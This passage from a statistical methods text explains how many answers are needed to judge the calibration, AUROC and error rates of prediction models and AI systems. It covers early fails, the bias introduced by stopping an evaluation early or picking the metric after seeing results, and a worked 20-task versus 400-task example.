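Calibration generally needs more data than ranking does, and how much more depends on how detailed the claim is. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, by Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, distinguishes several levels of calibration. The lowest requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall event rate, like a signed gap of zero. The next also requires a calibration slope of 1. The slope is the multiplier a logistic fit would apply to the predicted log-odds, and a value below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Later work by Collins and by Van Calster raised the usual minimum for a full calibration curve to 200 events and 200 non-events, according to *External validation of clinical prediction models* by Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021).

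Snell and colleagues then tested these floors in simulations. When half the patients had the outcome and the predictions were fairly spread out, the 95% interval for AUROC averaged 0.14 wide with 100 events and 100 non-events, and 0.09 with 200 of each. Precise estimates of calibration often needed more than 200 of each. The required number also depended on how widely the predictions varied, which a fixed floor does not reflect.

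*Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) replaced the floors with formulas. The researcher specifies an acceptable interval width, the expected event rate, the expected AUROC and the spread of the predictions. Each formula gives a sample size, and the largest becomes the minimum. For a model of heart valve failure, with events in 1.8% of patients, the minimum was 9,835 patients and 177 events. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to a model of deterioration in patients with covid-19, with events in 43%, and the minimum was 949 patients and 408 events. The 200-event floor is therefore higher than the heart valve model needs and about half of what the covid-19 model needs.

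The calibration slope determined the final sample size in both examples. In the covid-19 example, 347 patients were enough for an AUROC interval 0.1 wide, and 423 were enough to compare the average prediction with the event rate. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (2025) found that measures based on a cut-off also required fewer patients than the slope in this example. A study that only estimates the false-high rate can therefore be smaller than one that checks whether the percentages are accurate across the whole scale.

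Riley and colleagues simulated how sample size affects the calibration curve, treating the covid-19 model as perfectly calibrated. With 100 patients, the curve at a predicted risk of 0.9 ranged from about 0.6 to 1. With the 233 patients needed for 100 events, the curves typically varied by 0.20 to 0.25, and with 949 patients by 0.05 to 0.15. With 2,137 patients, they still varied by 0.05 to 0.10, and Riley and colleagues thought this small improvement might not justify the effort of recruiting so many more patients.

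These calculations also apply to AI systems if "events" means either correct or wrong answers, whichever are rarer. For a system that is right 95% of the time, getting at least 100 wrong answers requires checking about 2,000 answers, far more than the 430 needed for a standard error of 0.05 in AUROC. The accuracy of the calculated sample size depends on the guesses used to produce it. Riley and colleagues suggest a small pilot study when nobody knows how the predictions are distributed. They also increase the sample to allow for missing values. If 5% of patients are likely to be missing data, researchers need to recruit 999 to end up with 949 who have complete data.

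Many AI benchmarks have a fixed size, so the evaluator can't choose the number of tasks, but the same formulas show beforehand how precise the result could be. On a competition with 30 problems, a false-high rate near 0.3 would be uncertain by about 0.16 either way, even if every answer had high confidence. Splitting a benchmark into topics makes each result less precise. Bowyer and colleagues described the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in 2025 as having roughly 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. The rule would almost always return "insufficient evidence" for a category that small.

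### Why a fail can come early

Any minimum, even a calculated one, is partly a convention, because 81 high-confidence answers are only slightly more informative than 80. But calculating the minimum lets readers see what the evaluator chose. A reader who thinks a precision of 0.10 is too crude can put 0.05 into the formula and ask for 323 answers. Readers can't challenge a minimum of 100 in this way if the evaluator gives no reason for it.

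A minimum could also waste information if evaluators discarded every result below it, so they should publish the counts and the interval along with the verdict. In the running example, twenty teams with 20 checked answers each would all get "insufficient evidence", but together they would have 400 answers. If they used the same system, signal, prompt and checking method on comparable tasks, someone could pool their counts and reach a firmer verdict.

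The most serious objection to a minimum number of answers is that it could delay an alarm. If the first eight high-confidence answers are all wrong, the exact binomial 95% interval puts the true error rate above 0.63. A rule that required 81 answers before returning any verdict would hide this obvious failure. The minimum in step 5 therefore applies only to a pass.

Eight correct answers out of eight would not justify a pass, since the exact interval would still include error rates of up to 37%. With a margin of 20%, three wrong answers out of three are enough for a fail, but a pass takes at least 17 answers without an error, even before the planned minimum applies. A pass takes more answers because an acceptable error rate is close to zero, not because the rule is biased against the system. Several errors in a row are very unlikely if the system is acceptable, while several correct answers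 in a row are common even if it isn't.

Early fails need the exact interval instead of Wilson's. Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer Wilson's because the exact interval is wider than necessary, but Wilson's can be too narrow when there are only a handful of answers. After one wrong answer out of one, its lower limit is 0.21, so a single error would fail a system with a margin of 20%. The exact lower limit is 0.025. The evaluator should also read the answers before announcing an early fail. A checker that rejects every date in an unexpected format could mark eight correct answers as wrong, and eight attempts at one badly worded task would count as only one task.

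The higher standard for a pass means that good systems will sometimes take longer to approve than the interval alone would require. That is reasonable when a wrongful pass would give users bad answers and a delay only means more human review. If the delay itself is harmful, the evaluator can set a lower minimum in the plan.

### Stopping when the result looks good

The intervals assume that the number of tasks does not depend on the results. An evaluator who recomputes the interval as answers come in and stops at the first pass breaks this assumption. A single 95% interval misses the true value in 5% of evaluations. If the evaluator checks five times at equally spaced points in the data collection, at least one interval misses it in about 14% of evaluations, and with ten checks this rises to about 19%. For a system whose true error rate is exactly at the margin, five checks raise the chance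 of a wrongful pass from 2.5% to about 7%.

The simplest remedy is to check all the planned tasks before computing anything. An evaluator who wants to look earlier can plan the number of looks and use a stricter interval at each one. With five looks, 99% intervals keep the total chance of missing the true rate at or below 5%. Estimating a false-high rate near 0.3 to within 0.10 then takes 140 high-confidence answers instead of 81.

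After a verdict of "insufficient evidence", an evaluator may also be tempted to take repeated looks at the results, adding batches of answers until the verdict becomes "pass". Collecting more answers is often the right response, but the plan should specify whether the evaluation can be extended, by how much, and which stricter interval will apply at both stages. If the plan doesn't provide for an extension, the evaluator can publish the first verdict and run a separate evaluation on new tasks.

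An operator who sees a run of serious errors can stop using the system at once. The error rate measured at that point will tend to overestimate the true rate, because the operator stopped after an unlucky run. A report should state that the errors triggered the stop.

Choosing the metric after seeing the results has a similar effect to choosing the stopping point then. Hathidara fixed the main measure (AUROC within tasks over the first three steps) and the success criterion in advance. None of the four rewards met the criterion, and Hathidara reported this even though pooled AUROC had risen for all four. If the measure had not been fixed, the pooled figure could have become the headline result.

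### The rule applied to 20 tasks and to 400

In the running example, the margins for the two rates can come from the costs used earlier to set the cut-offs. At most 20% of high-confidence answers can be wrong, and at most 40% of low-confidence answers can be correct. Suppose the plan also requires an AUROC above 0.50 and an ECE of at most 0.05. The table compares the original 20 tasks with 400 independent tasks in the same proportions.

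| Metric | Margin | Interval, 20 tasks | Verdict | Interval, 400 tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-high rate | At most 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.60 | Insufficient evidence | 0.24 to 0.37 | Fail |
| False-low rate | At most 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.85 | Insufficient evidence | 0.39 to 0.61 | Insufficient evidence |
| AUROC | Above 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.86 | Insufficient evidence | 0.55 to 0.66 | Pass |
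| ECE | At most 0.05 | 0 to 0.53 | Insufficient evidence | 0.08 to 0.27 | Fail |

With 20 tasks, every interval includes its margin, so the rule returns "insufficient evidence". The operator still has to decide what to do with the system's answers, so the plan should name a default. Human review is a sensible default here because reviewing all 20 answers cost less than following the cut-offs.

With 400 tasks, 60 of the 200 high-confidence answers are wrong, and the whole interval for the error rate lies above 20%. ECE is still 0.17, but a calibrated system would average only about 0.03 on this many answers. The system's confidence percentages are therefore too inaccurate to use with these cut-offs.

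AUROC passes because the plan required only a signal better than guessing. With the same interval, the verdict would have been "insufficient evidence" at a margin of 0.60 and "fail" at 0.70. An evaluator who set the margin after seeing the interval could have chosen any of the three verdicts.

The false-low rate remains undecided because only 80 of the 400 answers have low confidence, and the lower end of the interval is just below the margin. If half the low-confidence answers continued to be correct, 94 of them would be enough for a fail, which would take about 470 tasks in total. A planned extension with a stricter interval would need more tasks.

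These verdicts require 400 separate tasks, because repeated attempts at the same task add much less information than new tasks do. Published tables can therefore make a sample look larger than it is. Ni and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition, so their 300 rows cover only 30 tasks.

If 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 were agreement shares instead of stated probabilities, the ECE row would read "not applicable" for both 20 and 400 tasks. The AUROC verdicts would stay the same. The false-high and false-low verdicts would also stay the same, provided that the evaluator had chosen the cut-offs using other answers.
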